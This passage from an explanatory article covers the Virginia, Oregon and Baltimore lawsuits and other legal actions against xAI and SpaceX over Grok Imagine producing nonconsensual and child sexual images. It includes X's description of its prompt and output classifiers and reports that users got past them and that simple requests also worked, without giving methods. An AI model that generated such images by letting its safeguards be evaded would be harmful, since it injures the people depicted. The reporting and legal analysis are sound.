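Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, Popular AI reports. Counted that way, 100 willful violations would cost at most $2.5 million, and the same number in Virginia would cost $250,000. Both amounts are small for a company of SpaceX's size.

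If a court instead counted one violation per affected consumer, a million Virginia accounts would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. I doubt a court would go that far, and Virginia would have to prove that the violations were willful. But because the counting method changes the maximum so much, lawyers will fight over it.

The Oregon complaint claims more than $1 million in total and leaves the exact penalty for trial. Forty violations at the maximum rate would be enough to reach $1 million.

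Both states also want the companies to give up gains from any violations, and are asking for court orders against further violations. Virginia is asking for restitution for consumers as well. Refunding subscription fees would be fairly simple, but it would not help a woman whose picture a stranger altered unless she was a subscriber. Consumer protection law lets a state act without waiting for thousands of victims to sue, but it is poorly suited to her injury because most of the money may go to the state or to customers.

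### What the complaints allege about version 1.0

Baltimore's complaint, filed seven weeks after the release of Grok Imagine 1.0, does not mention the version by name. It describes Grok Imagine's August 2025 launch, spicy mode, the image-editing functions that spread in late 2025, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February, the date most reports give for the 1.0 release.

The complaint may nevertheless describe the new model. The city says that users of the standalone app could animate uploaded or generated pictures into clips of 6 to 15 seconds with sound, and earlier versions made shorter clips. But the city alleges nothing about the decision to release the model.

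Coverage of the Virginia and Oregon complaints also focuses on the December editing tools and spicy mode. Silverman writes that child exploitation reports rose after Grok Imagine launched on X, apparently meaning the editing feature, since Grok Imagine itself had been on X for months. OPB reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's image generation and editing reached all users in December. Readers could easily mistake either statement for a reference to version 1.0.

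The courts could therefore decide all three consumer protection cases without ruling on whether xAI should have released version 1.0 when it did. The release could still become evidence, because both states' penalty limits apply to willful violations, which makes the companies' knowledge relevant. By 2 February they had received California's cease-and-desist letter and the letter from 35 attorneys general, and their January restrictions show that they recognized a problem. A lawyer could argue that the companies disregarded a known risk by launching a more capable video tool then without explaining its safeguards. xAI could answer that it had tightened its filters first.

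### X's statement of 23 November

X's safety team replied on the day of the suits, blaming users who had deliberately evaded the safeguards and calling for their prosecution. It said the company had acted promptly when it learned of the misuse.

The statement describes the safeguards in more detail than xAI's product page. According to the text Silverman quotes, classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and prohibited types) screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards. The protections "are designed to refuse" any request for explicit images of minors or real people. A filter designed this way can still miss many such requests, and the statement includes no failure rate. It also doesn't specify when the company introduced the screening, so it doesn't establish whether the screening was in place in January or on 2 February.

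"Promptly" overstates how quickly the companies acted. By their own account, they knew of the problem for 17 days before X announced the ban on revealing edits of real people.

Some users tried to evade the filters, and people who make CSAM or nonconsensual images are responsible for making them. But evasion doesn't explain why simple requests also worked, and it doesn't fully answer the states' legal claims. If the companies told consumers that their safeguards were effective while knowing that users routinely got past them, more evasion would make those assurances less accurate.

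X also said that it notifies law enforcement when people try to generate this content. But Oregon alleged that investigators received reports they couldn't use, and a report helps little if it lacks the information needed to find the person responsible.

### xAI's own lawsuits

In July xAI sued a Grok user. Such cases, of which So counts at least three, support the company's position that users are to blame, but they also carry a risk. To prove that someone used Grok to make illegal images, xAI would probably have to establish that Grok made them, and plaintiffs in other cases could then cite that against the company.

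The same month, xAI challenged a Minnesota law on tools that undress people in images. Such a law is important because it can require a company to prevent the images from being made. A criminal law on sharing deepfakes applies after somebody has made and shared a picture, and the consumer protection suits depend partly on what the companies promised.

xAI's own acceptable use policy, revised a month after the challenge, bans users from undressing real people. There is no strict contradiction, because a company can adopt a rule and still object to a state punishing it whenever a filter fails. Still, it leaves xAI opposing a legal limit on a function that it says nobody should use. If xAI wins, other states may have to rely on slower cases like those in Virginia and Oregon.

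### Status in December 2026

In the table, "no ruling reported" means no decision on liability has appeared in published coverage. Courts may have made procedural decisions that attracted little attention.

| Case | Began or extended to the images | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris criminal case | January 2026 | Criminal responsibility for sexual deepfakes and other offences | Prosecutor asked investigating judges to take over in May |
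| Ofcom | January | Duties under the Online Safety Act | No decision published |
| California attorney general | January | Explicit deepfakes and CSAM | No decision published and no lawsuit reported |
| Canadian privacy commissioner | January | Use of personal information | Finding published in June; no power to fine |
| European Commission | January | Assessing and reducing Grok's risks on X | No decision published |
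| UK Information Commissioner | February | Use of personal data | No decision published |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February | Use of personal data under the GDPR | No decision published |
| Offlimits, Amsterdam | Hearing in March | Whether Grok must stop making nonconsensual nude images | Court ordered a ban |
| Ashley St. Clair | January | Defective design | No ruling reported |
| Jane Doe class action | 23 January | xAI's liability to people whose pictures Grok altered | No ruling reported |
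| Tennessee teenagers | 16 March | xAI's liability for sexual images of minors | No ruling reported |
| Baltimore | 24 March | Misleading safety claims and unfair practices | No ruling reported |
| Jess Asato | June | Liability for sexualized images of her | No ruling reported |
| xAI against a Grok user | July | The user's responsibility for images made with Grok | No ruling reported |
| xAI against Minnesota's law | July | Whether the state can enforce its law on undressing tools | No ruling reported |
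| Virginia | 23 November | Misleading safety claims and concealed risks | Pending |
| Oregon | 23 November | Misleading safety claims, undisclosed defects and unconscionable practices | Pending |
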